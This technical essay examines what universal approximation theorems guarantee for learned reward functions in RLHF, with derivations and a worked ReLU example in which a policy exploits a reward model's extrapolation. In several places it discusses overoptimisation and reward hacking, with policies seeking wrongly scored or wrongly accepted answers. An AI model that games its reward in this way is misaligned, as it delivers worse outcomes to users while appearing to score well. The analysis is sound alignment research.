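# Universal approximation theorems and extrapolation: what they guarantee for learned reward functions

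## Learned reward functions and the terms needed to judge them

A universal approximation theorem guarantees that, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any margin of error, some neural network of a given kind stays within that margin of the function over the whole region. A reward function gives each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system adjusts its behaviour to collect more of that number. When engineers have no formula for what they want, they can fit a neural network to human judgements and use it as the reward function. If a neural network can approximate any continuous function, does it follow that it can learn what people want well enough for another system to optimise the result?

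An approximation theorem applies only if there is a function to approximate. Here that function is the true reward, which scores outcomes as the designer wants. Usually nobody can write it down, and engineers know it only through samples or judgements. A proxy reward is any function that a system optimises in its place. A reward model is a proxy learned from data, usually by training a neural network on human comparisons. The policy is the system that chooses actions or writes answers, and training pushes it towards high scores. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) describes this arrangement as learning what to achieve separately from learning how to achieve it.

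### From comparisons to scores

People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to grade one answer or write an ideal one, so reward functions are usually learned from comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) extended this method to deep networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which clip was better.

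For language models, the pair is two answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, warns that political positions change, and suggests checking a recent source. The user prefers the longer reply, and the label records only that choice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, used a team of about 40 contractors and 33,000 prompts for the reward model. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

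Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how a person with a given reward would choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Each item has a positive strength $p$, and a judge picks $a$ over $b$ with probability $p_a/(p_a+p_b)$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) then rewrites each strength as $p = e^{r}$, so that the score $r$ can be any real number. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r(a)}$ gives

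$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}} = \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Chess players will recognise the idea, and Christiano and colleagues draw the comparison themselves: a difference in Elo points predicts who wins a game in much the same way.

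The reward model itself is usually a language model with its last layer removed and a new one in its place that outputs a single number. Training is by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the weights until the recorded choices are as probable as the model can make them. For $n$ comparisons, with $y^w_i$ the answer the person chose for prompt $x_i$ and $y^l_i$ the one they passed over, this amounts to minimising

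$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y^w_i)-r(x_i,y^l_i)\big).$$

A pair adds 0.31 to the sum if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers and 73 choose $a$. The score gap that fits best is $\log(73/27)$, or about 1, which is the log odds of choosing $a$. If all 100 choose $a$, no finite gap is best because widening it always raises the likelihood, so something outside the data, such as a penalty on large weights, has to limit the gap. Because people also make mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however large the gap is.

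Adding a constant $c$ to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, because $(r(a)+c)-(r(b)+c)=r(a)-r(b)$. Scores of 2 and 1 predict the same 73% preference probability as scores of 102 and 101, and no number of comparisons will favour one version over the other. The InstructGPT team fixed the constant by convention, shifting the scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) explains that adding a different constant for each prompt also leaves every preference probability unchanged, since people only compare answers to the same prompt. A poem that scores 5 is therefore not necessarily better than a proof that scores 3 on a different prompt.

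Doubling every score raises that 73% to 88%, so comparisons do determine the size of the gaps between scores, but only if human choices follow the logistic curve. Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model needs only to put answers in the right order. The right order is enough to pick the best of several answers, but the training objective described below also depends on the size of the gaps, which it weighs against a penalty.

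*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the Bradley-Terry model assumes that preferences are transitive, that they depend only on the difference between the options' scores, with one score per option, and that comparisons are independent of each other and of who makes them. It adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. If someone reliably prefers $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, no set of scores reproduces all three choices. A larger network does not help, because there is no reward function to approximate. Disagreement between people raises a similar difficulty. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A single reward model treats their disagreements as noise around a shared opinion, but they may reflect real differences of opinion.

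*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the fitted model ranks two actions wrongly even though nobody violates transitivity. An evaluator always values action A at 1, but values action B at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, when they overlook its merit. Comparisons then favour A 60% of the time, so the fitted model scores A above B, although the evaluator values B at 4 on average.

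### Training a policy, and checking answers by program

Once the reward model exists, engineers freeze it, at least for a while, and train the policy to score well on it. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, the average runs over prompts $x$ and the policy's own answers $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it holds the answers close to those on which the reward model trained.

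The policy that maximises this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The rescaling cancels any constant added to all the scores for a prompt, so the freedom in the scores doesn't affect the policy. Differences between scores matter more as $\beta$ gets smaller. If two answers are 3 points apart, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one over the other by about 20 when $\beta = 1$, and by about ten trillion when $\beta = 0.1$. An error of 3 points in the reward model has the same effect as a real difference of 3 points.

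In practice, policies only approximate this optimum, through many small updates on sampled answers. Best-of-N sampling saves the compute needed for these updates by leaving the policy unchanged. It draws N answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest. Both methods increase the proxy reward. Overoptimisation means optimising the proxy past the point where the true reward starts to fall.

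A verifier has a narrower job than a reward model because it judges only whether an answer, or one step of an answer, is correct. It may be an exact program, such as a checker that compares a final number with the known solution or a suite of tests that runs submitted code. The score is then typically 1 or 0 and doesn't have to be inferred from noisy human choices. Liu and colleagues point out that the difficulty shifts to finding the rare answers that pass, and that such checks leave out helpfulness, safety and tone. An exact program can still be a proxy, since code can pass every test and fail on an untested input. A verifier may also be a neural network trained to recognise correct work, in which case the questions about reward models apply to it too.

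### Where the data are and where the policy goes

Whether a reward model is accurate depends on which inputs one asks about, and a few terms from statistics keep the cases apart.

The *support* of a data distribution is the smallest closed set of inputs with probability 1. If every summary in the training data has between 24 and 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), a 300-token summary is outside the support.

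The *data manifold* is the lower-dimensional set near which real data are thought to lie. For example, photographs of a face fill a tiny part of the space of all pixel grids. Turning the head or changing the light moves a picture along the manifold, while scrambling the pixels takes it off.

*Extrapolation* is prediction at inputs outside the support of the training data. A model trained only on the prices of homes between 50 and 200 square metres extrapolates when it predicts the price of a 900-square-metre home.

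*Distribution shift* is a difference between a model's training inputs and the inputs it receives in use. It does not require extrapolation. If 1% of the training answers were in verse and the policy later writes verse 90% of the time, the inputs have shifted substantially but remain within the support of the training distribution.

That last case is the more common one with text. A language model that samples from its full output distribution gives every string up to its length limit a nonzero probability, so hardly any answer is strictly outside the support. But *coverage*, meaning how much probability the training distribution gives to the inputs that a policy produces, still varies. A kind of answer that turns up once in a billion samples is inside the support, but a dataset of 33,000 prompts will almost certainly not include an example of it.

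*Regret* measures the true reward lost by using a bad proxy. It equals the true reward of the best available policy minus that of the policy chosen. If the best available policy would earn 10 on average and the trained policy earns 7, the regret is 3.

### Four questions in place of one

The opening question combines several questions, and answering yes to the easiest is no evidence about the rest. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) divides the theory of deep learning similarly. Approximation theory describes what networks can represent before any training, while optimisation and generalisation need theories of their own.

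A universal approximation theorem addresses only one of the four questions, whether a good network exists. Leike and colleagues offer an even simpler existence argument for reward functions. They consider a function that gives reward only if the history so far belongs to the set of all histories in which the system behaves as its user intends. If that set is not empty, a correct reward function exists. The argument is sound, but as they go on to say, it does not help in finding the function, and one still has to ask about the capacity of the model, the amount of data, generalisation, and the resulting behaviour.

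The data may not single out one reward function. In the South African example, the preferred answer was correct but also longer and more cautious, so a reward for naming the right president and a reward for length both fit the choice. More comparisons would separate the two only if some paired a short correct answer with a long wrong one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, state when such ambiguity matters. Two reward functions that would generate exactly the same data cannot be told apart, even with infinite data. This is harmless if both lead to the same result in the intended use, as with the added constant, but rewarding length and rewarding correctness lead to different policies.

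Even if some network closely approximates the intended reward function, training may not find it. A learning algorithm starts from some initial weights, uses the slope of the loss to adjust them, and ends at one of the many networks that fit the comparisons about equally well. Which one it reaches depends on the architecture, the starting point and the algorithm. A larger network can in general represent more functions, but size alone does not determine whether training succeeds. The InstructGPT team used reward models with 6 billion parameters, partly to save computation and partly because training at 175 billion could be unstable.

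A reward model is judged on held-out comparisons from the same source as its training data, but the optimised policy moves towards whatever scores highest. Liu and colleagues stress that accuracy on the original distribution does not guarantee accuracy on the new one. Suppose there are a thousand possible answers with true rewards ranging from 0 to 10, and the reward model is exactly right about 999 of them. The remaining answer has a true reward of 0, but the model gives it a 12. The average error is 0.012, so the model would look excellent in a test on randomly drawn answers. Yet a policy that picks the highest-scoring answer picks the worthless one every time. Its regret, the difference between the best available true reward and the one it gets, is 10, the largest possible.

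## Universal approximation theorems, from 1885 to 1993

In 1885 Karl Weierstrass proved the first universal approximation theorem, which was about polynomials. For every continuous function $f$ on a closed interval and every tolerance $\varepsilon>0$, some polynomial $p$ satisfies $|f(x)-p(x)|<\varepsilon$ at every point of the interval. The function may have corners or wiggle a great deal, and it need not have a known formula. The theorem bounds the uniform error, which is the largest error anywhere on the interval, rather than just the average error.

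The theorem guarantees nothing outside the interval. Adding $0.0025x^{10}$ to a polynomial that fits some function on $[0,1]$ changes its values there by at most 0.0025, but raises its value at $x=6$ by about 151,000.

In the 1930s Marshall Stone generalized Weierstrass's theorem. His version, the Stone-Weierstrass theorem, replaces the interval with any compact set (in ordinary space, a closed and bounded one) and polynomials with any family of continuous functions that meets three conditions. The family must include a non-zero constant, it must include all sums, products and constant multiples of its members, and for any two distinct points some member must take different values there.

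Neural networks raised the same question a century after Weierstrass. Minsky and Papert had shown in 1969 that a perceptron, a network with no hidden layer, can represent only a narrow class of functions. By the late 1980s networks with hidden layers were doing well in many applications, and Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, asked whether this reflected a general capability or a run of luck with the choice of problems. A network with one hidden layer computes

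$$G(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\alpha_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+\theta_j).$$

Each of the $N$ hidden units takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a threshold $\theta_j$ and applies a fixed function $\sigma$, the activation. The output is the sum of the results, weighted by $\alpha_j$. In the 1980s $\sigma$ was usually the logistic function, the same S-shaped curve that converts a difference between scores into a preference probability. Today a common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0,t)$.

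In 1957 Andrey Kolmogorov proved that sums and compositions of functions of one variable can represent every continuous function of several variables exactly. Some researchers thought this had already settled the matter, but his construction needs different one-variable functions for each target, whereas a network uses the same $\sigma$ throughout. With $\sigma$ fixed, exact representation isn't always possible. For example, a sum of logistic curves is smooth everywhere, so it can't reproduce a function with a corner, however many units it has.

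### The proofs of 1989 and what came after

Three groups proved the theorem for networks at almost the same time, using different methods. Funahashi (1989), in *On the Approximate Realization of Continuous Mappings by Neural Networks*, proved it for networks with one hidden layer. A 1988 report under the same title had dealt with four-layer networks. Funahashi started from a formula by Irie and Miyake that expresses a function as an integral over infinitely many units. The formula requires an activation with a finite total area under its graph, which an S-shaped curve lacks, so he subtracted one shifted S-curve from another to get a bump. He then limited the integral to a finite range and replaced it with a finite sum in which each term is a pair of units.

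Funahashi first extends the target function from the compact set to the whole space, keeping it continuous and making it zero far away. Many such extensions exist, and the proof works with any of them. The values outside the set are chosen for convenience and carry no information about the target.

Hornik and colleagues used Stone's theorem. They first let the network multiply the outputs of its units, so that the product of any two networks is also in the family, as Stone's theorem requires. They then removed the multiplications by using cosine units and the identity $\cos a\cos b=\tfrac12[\cos(a+b)+\cos(a-b)]$, which turns every product into a sum. Finally, they showed that sums of any "squashing function", a non-decreasing function that runs from 0 to 1, can approximate a cosine over a bounded range. Their squashing functions may have jumps, whereas Funahashi's had to be continuous. Cybenko's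 *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (1989) proves the theorem by contradiction.

These proofs all relied on activations of a particular shape. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, showed that any continuous, bounded and non-constant activation is enough, and concluded that universality comes from the architecture rather than from the choice of $\sigma$. ReLU is unbounded, so that result does not cover it. ReLU networks are still universal, because $\max(0,t)-\max(0,t-1)$ is a ramp from 0 to 1, which Funahashi lists among the functions his theorem allows.

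Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) proved in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* that networks with one hidden layer are universal if and only if the activation is not a polynomial. The result requires a mild assumption on the activation, which permits some jumps. A polynomial activation fails because its degree is fixed. If $\sigma$ is a cubic, every unit computes a cubic and so does any sum of units, so no number of units can approximate a function that no cubic approximates well. Weierstrass's polynomials don't have this limit because their degree can grow.

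For the other direction, suppose that $\sigma$ is smooth and not a polynomial. With one input, two units can compute

$$\frac{\sigma((w+h)x+\theta)-\sigma(wx+\theta)}{h},$$

which approaches $x\,\sigma'(wx+\theta)$ as $h$ shrinks. Repeating the step $k$ times gives $x^k\sigma^{(k)}(wx+\theta)$, where $\sigma^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th derivative. Now set $w=0$. What remains is $x^k$ times the constant $\sigma^{(k)}(\theta)$, and because $\sigma$ is not a polynomial, some choice of $\theta$ makes that constant non-zero. Networks can therefore come as close as desired to every power of $x$, hence to every polynomial, and by Weierstrass's theorem to every continuous function on a closed interval. If $\sigma$ has corners or jumps, Leshno and colleagues first smooth it by averaging shifted copies.

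The thresholds matter too. With $\sigma=\sin$ and no thresholds, every network with one input is an odd function, meaning that $G(-x)=-G(x)$, so none can approximate a cosine on $[-1,1]$.

### The order of the quantifiers

Fix a continuous activation that is not a polynomial, and a number of inputs $n$. The theorem then reads:

$$\forall f\in C(\mathbb{R}^n)\quad \forall K\subset\mathbb{R}^n \text{ compact}\quad \forall\varepsilon>0\quad \exists\, N,\alpha_j,w_j,\theta_j:\quad \max_{x\in K}|G(x)-f(x)|<\varepsilon.$$

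For any continuous function, compact set and tolerance, there is a network whose error stays below the tolerance over the whole set. The network can depend on all three, so changing any of them may require a different network.

If the true reward is continuous in the inputs, the theorem applies to it, as it does to every other continuous reward. Networks can closely approximate both a continuous reward for correctness and a continuous reward for length, so the theorem gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

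A network with a continuous activation cannot exactly reproduce a pass-or-fail verdict, because the verdict jumps from 0 to 1 and the network's output has to pass through the values in between. Cybenko proved that the wrongly judged inputs can still be confined to as small a total volume as one likes, but he noted that this "does not guarantee their location". Even a small volume of errors can be a problem when a policy searches for wrongly accepted answers, because it needs to find only one.

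**Each compact set.** The set can be as large as one wants, but one has to name it before the network. If the order were reversed, a single network would have to be close to $f$ on every compact set, and so on the whole of space. For ReLU networks this already fails with $f(x)=x^2$. A finite number of ReLU units has a finite number of bends, so beyond the last bend the network is a straight line and the parabola leaves it behind. (There are separate theorems for unbounded inputs, with other conditions.)

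The set also has to be closed. Hornik gives the example of a function that equals 0 between $-1$ and 0 and equals 1 between 0 and 1, with the point 0 left out. It is continuous on that set, but no function that is continuous on the whole line can match it there to within less than 1/2.

The theorem holds for any positive tolerance, but not for zero. It gives no rate at which the network must grow as the tolerance shrinks or the number of inputs rises. Cybenko suspected that the great majority of problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms", because cutting each axis into ten pieces makes ten cells with one input and ten billion with ten inputs.

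Cybenko's theorem sets no limit on how many units the network has or how large its weights are, and he says that he has dealt only with whether such a network exists. The weights can be very large. In the construction by Leshno and colleagues, the output weights needed to approximate $x^k$ are of the order of $1/h^k$, which is a million for $k=3$ and $h=0.01$.

The same authors remark that, with a suitably chosen continuous activation, a single hidden unit is enough to approximate every continuous function on every closed interval. One can build such an activation by placing approximations to a dense list of functions side by side along its graph. The network is then a lookup table in which the weight and threshold select the right stretch of the graph. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap*, an essay on learning theory posted to an online forum, makes the related point that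 universality does not distinguish neural networks from polynomials or actual lookup tables.

Hornik and colleagues also proved that a network with $n$ hidden units can match any values at $n$ distinct points. A perfect fit to the training data is therefore always possible, even if the values are random. How to find a good network from samples alone is a statistical question.

**Over the whole set.** The final part of the statement is what would make the theorem valuable for a reward model. Suppose a network is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward everywhere on $K$, and a policy picks the point $\hat x$ in $K$ that the network scores highest. If $x^*$ is the point of $K$ with the highest true reward, then

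$$f(x^*)<G(x^*)+\varepsilon\le G(\hat x)+\varepsilon<f(\hat x)+2\varepsilon,$$

so the regret is less than $2\varepsilon$. A small average error gives no such protection: in the earlier example of a thousand answers, one large error cost the policy everything. The bound holds only if the network really is uniformly close and the policy picks from $K$ and nowhere else.

### A proof for one input and ReLU units

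With one input and ReLU units, the theorem can be proved by constructing the network. Let $f$ be continuous on $[a,b]$ and choose a tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$. Because $[a,b]$ is compact (closed and bounded), $f$ is uniformly continuous, which means there is a single distance $\delta > 0$ such that any two points within $\delta$ of each other have values of $f$ that differ by less than $\varepsilon$. This can fail on an interval that isn't compact. For example, $1/x$ is continuous for $0<x\le 1$, but it gets steeper without limit near 0, and no single $\delta$ is small enough.

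Place knots $a=t_0<t_1<\dots<t_m=b$ no more than $\delta$ apart, and let $g$ be the function that joins the values of $f$ at the knots with straight lines. At any point $x$ between two neighbouring knots, $g(x)$ is a weighted average of the values of $f$ at those knots. Both values are within $\varepsilon$ of $f(x)$, so their average is too, and the uniform error of $g$ is below $\varepsilon$.

It remains to write $g$ as a network. Let $s_i$ be the slope of $g$ between $t_{i-1}$ and $t_i$. Then on $[a,b]$

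$$g(x)=f(a)+s_1\max(0,x-t_0)+\sum_{i=2}^{m}(s_i-s_{i-1})\max(0,x-t_{i-1}).$$

Each unit is zero until $x$ passes its knot, then changes the slope by the required amount. The constant $f(a)$ is an output threshold, or the output of one more unit with input weight zero. The proof therefore needs $m$ units for $m$ pieces and uses the value of $f$ at every knot.

Leshno and colleagues show that if networks are universal for one input, they are universal for any number of inputs. This is because sums of functions that each vary in only one direction can approximate every continuous function of several variables. For example, the product of two inputs is such a sum: $xy=\tfrac14(x+y)^2-\tfrac14(x-y)^2$. A one-input network can approximate each square, with $x+y$ or $x-y$ as its input.

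### Cybenko's proof by contradiction

Cybenko's argument works for any number of inputs and does not construct a network. If a collection of ordinary vectors fails to span a space, some non-zero vector is perpendicular to all of them. Cybenko applies this idea to functions by treating them as vectors, and shows that no non-zero vector is perpendicular to every hidden unit.

Take the $n$-dimensional unit cube and the set $S$ of all functions that one-hidden-layer networks with a continuous S-shaped activation can compute on it. Suppose that some continuous function stays a positive distance away from every member of $S$. The Hahn-Banach theorem, a standard result about spaces of functions, then supplies a non-zero linear operation that turns every member of $S$ into 0. By another standard result, the Riesz representation theorem, this operation is integration against a signed measure $\mu$,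 which is a way of spreading positive and negative weight over the cube. Since each hidden unit is itself a member of $S$,

$$\int \sigma(w\cdot x+\theta)\,d\mu(x)=0\quad\text{for every } w \text{ and } \theta.$$

As the weights grow, the S-curve steepens towards a step that is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. Shifting the curve changes the unit's value on the boundary itself. The integral is zero for every shift, so $\mu$ must give zero total weight to the boundary and zero to the region on either side of it. The same is true of any slab between two parallel boundaries.

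A cosine wave across the cube varies in only one direction, so a stack of thin slabs with suitable heights can approximate it. Each slab integrates to zero against $\mu$, so the cosine wave does too, and the same argument applies to sine waves. Only the zero measure gives zero for every sine and cosine wave, but $\mu$ was assumed to be non-zero, so the function that no network could approach cannot exist.

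Neither proof depends on having many layers. Funahashi had already suggested studying whether deeper networks could reach the same accuracy with fewer units, and for some functions they can. The forum essay collects examples such as sawtooth functions, for which a shallow network needs exponentially more units than a deep one, and adds that training often fails to find the deep solution. Lu and colleagues in 2017 and Hanin and Sellke in 2018 studied ReLU networks with fixed width and growing depth. With $n$ inputs and one output, the minimum width that lets such networks approximate any continuous function on a compact set is $n+1$. Kidger and Lyons extended such results to a wide range of other activations in 2020. Pinkus surveyed the field in *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks* (1999), ten years after the first proofs, and judged that even the fairly simple MLP model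 was not well understood mathematically.

### Two networks that score the length of an answer

Suppose the true reward of an answer depends only on its length $x$ in pages and equals $4x-x^2$. The reward rises to 4 at two pages, then falls to $-12$ at six. The training data cover only answers of up to one page, the interval $[0,1]$, and give their exact rewards. The policy may write anything from zero to six pages.

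Apply the ReLU construction to $[0,1]$ with ten pieces of length 0.1. The first slope is 3.9, and each later slope is 0.2 lower, which gives the network

$$g(x)=3.9\max(0,x)-0.2\big[\max(0,x-0.1)+\dots+\max(0,x-0.9)\big].$$

Between neighbouring knots $t$ and $t+0.1$, the true reward exceeds the network by $(x-t)(t+0.1-x)$. This gap is largest halfway between the knots, so the uniform error on $[0,1]$ is $0.05\times0.05=0.0025$. If the policy were limited to at most one page, it would choose one page, which is also the right choice within that limit.

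The last slope is $3.9-9\times0.2=2.1$. No unit changes the slope after $x=0.9$, so the network continues upwards in a straight line from its value of 3 at one page. At six pages it gives $3+5\times2.1=13.5$, its highest score on $[0,6]$. A policy that maximises this score writes six pages and gets a true reward of $-12$. Writing two pages would have given it 4, so its regret is 16.

Subtracting $3.1\max(0,x-1)$ adds an eleventh unit that is zero for every $x$ up to 1, so the scores on $[0,1]$ don't change. Beyond one page the slope becomes $2.1-3.1=-1$, and the highest score is now at one page. The policy writes one page and earns 3, and the regret falls to 1.

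For $K=[0,1]$ and any tolerance above 0.0025, both networks meet the theorem's error bound. They agree exactly on $[0,1]$, where all the data would lie, so a larger sample would not distinguish them. Adding a few units with bends beyond one page could put the peak at any length up to six pages. Which continuation a trained network would have depends on the training procedure.

Greater accuracy on $[0,1]$ doesn't help either. With a hundred pieces instead of ten, the uniform error falls by a factor of 100, to 0.000025. The last slope is 2.01, the score at six pages is 13.05, and the regret is still 16.

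| Network | Hidden units | Uniform error on $[0,1]$ | Length chosen from $[0,6]$ | Score there | True reward there | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pieces on $[0,1]$ | 10 | 0.0025 | 6 | 13.5 | −12 | 16 |
| The same, plus one unit | 11 | 0.0025 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A hundred pieces on $[0,1]$ | 100 | 0.000025 | 6 | 13.05 | −12 | 16 |
| Sixty pieces on $[0,6]$ | 60 | 0.0025 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

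Hornik and colleagues concluded from their theorem that any failure in an application must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a target that the inputs don't fully determine. None of these describes the ten-piece network's failure well. Length determines the reward exactly, and ten units are enough for the required accuracy. Even if one calls the failure inadequate learning, the network could not learn where the reward turns down from any number of answers of up to one page.

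The theorem also applies on $K=[0,6]$, as the last network in the table shows. With sixty pieces of length 0.1, the network has a uniform error of 0.0025 over the whole range, and the policy picks two pages, with no regret. But building this network requires the true reward at the fifty knots beyond one page, and the data contain none of those values.

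## Theorems for unbounded inputs, average error and text, 1989 to 2024

The classical theorem places no condition on a network outside the chosen compact set, so the ten-piece network could fit every answer of up to one page and still lead a policy to write six pages. Other theorems cover a wider range of inputs, and some cover all inputs. The question is whether any of them would rule out the six-page mistake.

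### Closeness on average

In 1989, alongside their uniform result, Hornik and colleagues dropped the compact set by changing what "close" means. They describe the inputs by a probability measure $\mu$, which gives the relative frequency of each kind of input, and count two functions as close if they are unlikely to differ by much on an input drawn from $\mu$. In this sense, networks with one hidden layer and any squashing activation can approximate every measurable function on all of $\mathbb{R}^n$, whatever $\mu$ is. Nearly every function that comes up in practice is measurable, including functions with jumps, so the result covers a verifier's pass-or-fail verdict.

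In 1991 Hornik proved a similar theorem for the average error

$$\left(\int |f(x)-G(x)|^p\,d\mu(x)\right)^{1/p},\qquad 1\le p<\infty,$$

where $p=2$ gives the square root of the mean squared error. The target only needs a finite average of $|f|^p$. The theorem holds for any bounded, non-constant activation and any finite measure, including normally distributed inputs, which have no outer limit. It extends to ReLU because, as Hornik points out, one bounded, non-constant function among the networks is enough, and the ramp made from two ReLU units is one.

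These theorems apply more broadly because they give rare inputs little weight. Hornik and colleagues also show that some network stays within $\varepsilon$ of the target on a compact set whose probability under $\mu$ is above $1-\varepsilon$. The user chooses the compact set in the classical theorem, but here it depends on the target and on $\mu$, so the user cannot control which inputs fall outside it.

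In the length example, suppose one answer in a million is six pages long and all the others have at most one page. At six pages the ten-piece network gives 13.5 and the true reward is $-12$, an error of 25.5. If we ignore the errors on the shorter answers, which never exceed 0.0025, the average error is $25.5\times10^{-6/p}$. This equals 0.0000255 for $p=1$, 0.0255 for $p=2$ and 6.4 for $p=10$. As $p$ grows, the average error approaches the largest error, 25.5, but Hornik's theorem covers only finite $p$.

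The policy still writes six pages every time, so the average error over its own answers is 25.5. A random sample of 33,000 answers has only a 3% chance of containing a six-page one. The theorem guarantees that better networks exist, because the tolerance can be arbitrarily small, but such a sample would rarely help to find one.

### Uniform closeness on the whole space

*Noncompact uniform universal approximation* (van Nuland, 2023) proves a stronger theorem that bounds the largest error over all of $\mathbb{R}^n$. It applies to every continuous function that vanishes at infinity, meaning that its values approach zero as the input moves away from the origin in any direction. One hidden layer is enough. The activation must be continuous and not itself a straight line, and it must approach a straight line at each end, though not necessarily the same one. ReLU, its smooth variant GELU, and all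 the S-shaped activations meet these conditions.

With one input, it is easy to see why ReLU works. The combination

$$\max(0,x)-2\max(0,x-1)+\max(0,x-2)$$

is a tent that rises to 1 at $x=1$ and is zero outside the interval from 0 to 2. Narrower tents, placed side by side, can follow any function that dies away at both ends. In general, van Nuland shows that an activation works if and only if one-input networks can come arbitrarily close to some non-zero function that vanishes at infinity.

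The problem is harder with two inputs. A hidden unit depends on its inputs only through one weighted sum, so its graph over the plane can be a ridge that runs to infinity without losing height. No finite sum of such units vanishes at infinity unless it is zero everywhere, but finite sums can come arbitrarily close to other functions that do vanish. Suppose $N$ narrow ridges of height 1 pass through the origin at evenly spaced angles, and each is multiplied by $2\pi/N$. At the origin they add up to $2\pi$. Far enough away, at most two of them overlap, so their sum is at most $4\pi/N$, or about 0.013 for a thousand ridges.

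The condition at infinity can be loosened, but not dropped. Van Nuland calls it a common misconception that networks can uniformly approximate every continuous function on $\mathbb{R}^n$, and gives $\sin x$ and $e^x$ as counterexamples. Each logistic unit levels off as $x$ grows, so a network of them approaches some constant $L$. The sine keeps returning to 1 and $-1$, at least one of which is 1 or more away from $L$. The largest error is therefore never below 1, which is no better than a network that outputs zero everywhere. A ReLU network is a straight line beyond its last bend. If the line is flat, the same argument applies, and if it slopes, the error grows without bound. The exponential outgrows every constant and every straight line. A specially chosen activation can avoid this problem. For example, if $\sigma$ is itself the sine, one unit reproduces $\sin x$ exactly.

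For bounded activations with different limits at plus and minus infinity, such as the logistic function, van Nuland determines exactly which functions networks can approximate. With one input, these are the continuous functions that have a finite limit at each end. With more inputs, networks with two hidden layers can approximate more functions than networks with one, but further layers add nothing. His example is a smooth version of AND, which is 1 when two inputs are both large and 0 when either is negative. Every one-layer network, however many units it has, differs from this function by at least 1/4 somewhere. A reward for answers that are both correct and safe could have this shape.

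Van Nuland's theorem applies to the length example if the reward is changed to $4x-x^2$ up to four pages and zero for anything longer, because the reward then vanishes at infinity. A ReLU network with 41 units, one for each of forty pieces of length 0.1 and one to flatten the slope at four pages, has an error of at most 0.0025 at every length. A policy with no length limit would choose two pages and have no regret.

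Van Nuland writes that uniform approximation on the whole space makes it possible, in theory, to train a network to a precision that holds for every input. The 41-unit network has that precision. But its first ten units are exactly the ten-piece network, and the other 31 output zero for every answer of up to one page, so data on such answers cannot determine the output weights of those 31 units.

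### Tolerances that grow with distance

Many functions neither vanish nor level off as their inputs grow. *Global universal approximation of functional input maps on weighted spaces* (Cuchiero, Schmocker and Teichmann, 2023) includes them by letting the allowed error grow with the size of the input. Its motivating examples include price paths in mathematical finance, which random models don't confine to a compact set. *Operator Surrogates* (2026) explains that uniform approximation on non-compact sets is generally impossible when the inputs are whole functions sampled on a grid.

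Neufeld and Schmocker (2024), in *Universal approximation results for neural networks with non-polynomial activation function*, treat the case of ordinary numerical inputs and extend it to derivatives. Without derivatives, they measure the error by

$$\sup_{u}\frac{|f(u)-G(u)|}{(1+|u|)^{\gamma}}$$

for some chosen $\gamma>0$. A continuous function is eligible if $f(u)/(1+|u|)^\gamma$ goes to zero as $|u|$ grows, and any eligible activation that is not a polynomial will do. The sine is eligible for every $\gamma$. With $\gamma=3$, so are ReLU and the original reward $4x-x^2$. The exponential is not eligible for any $\gamma$.

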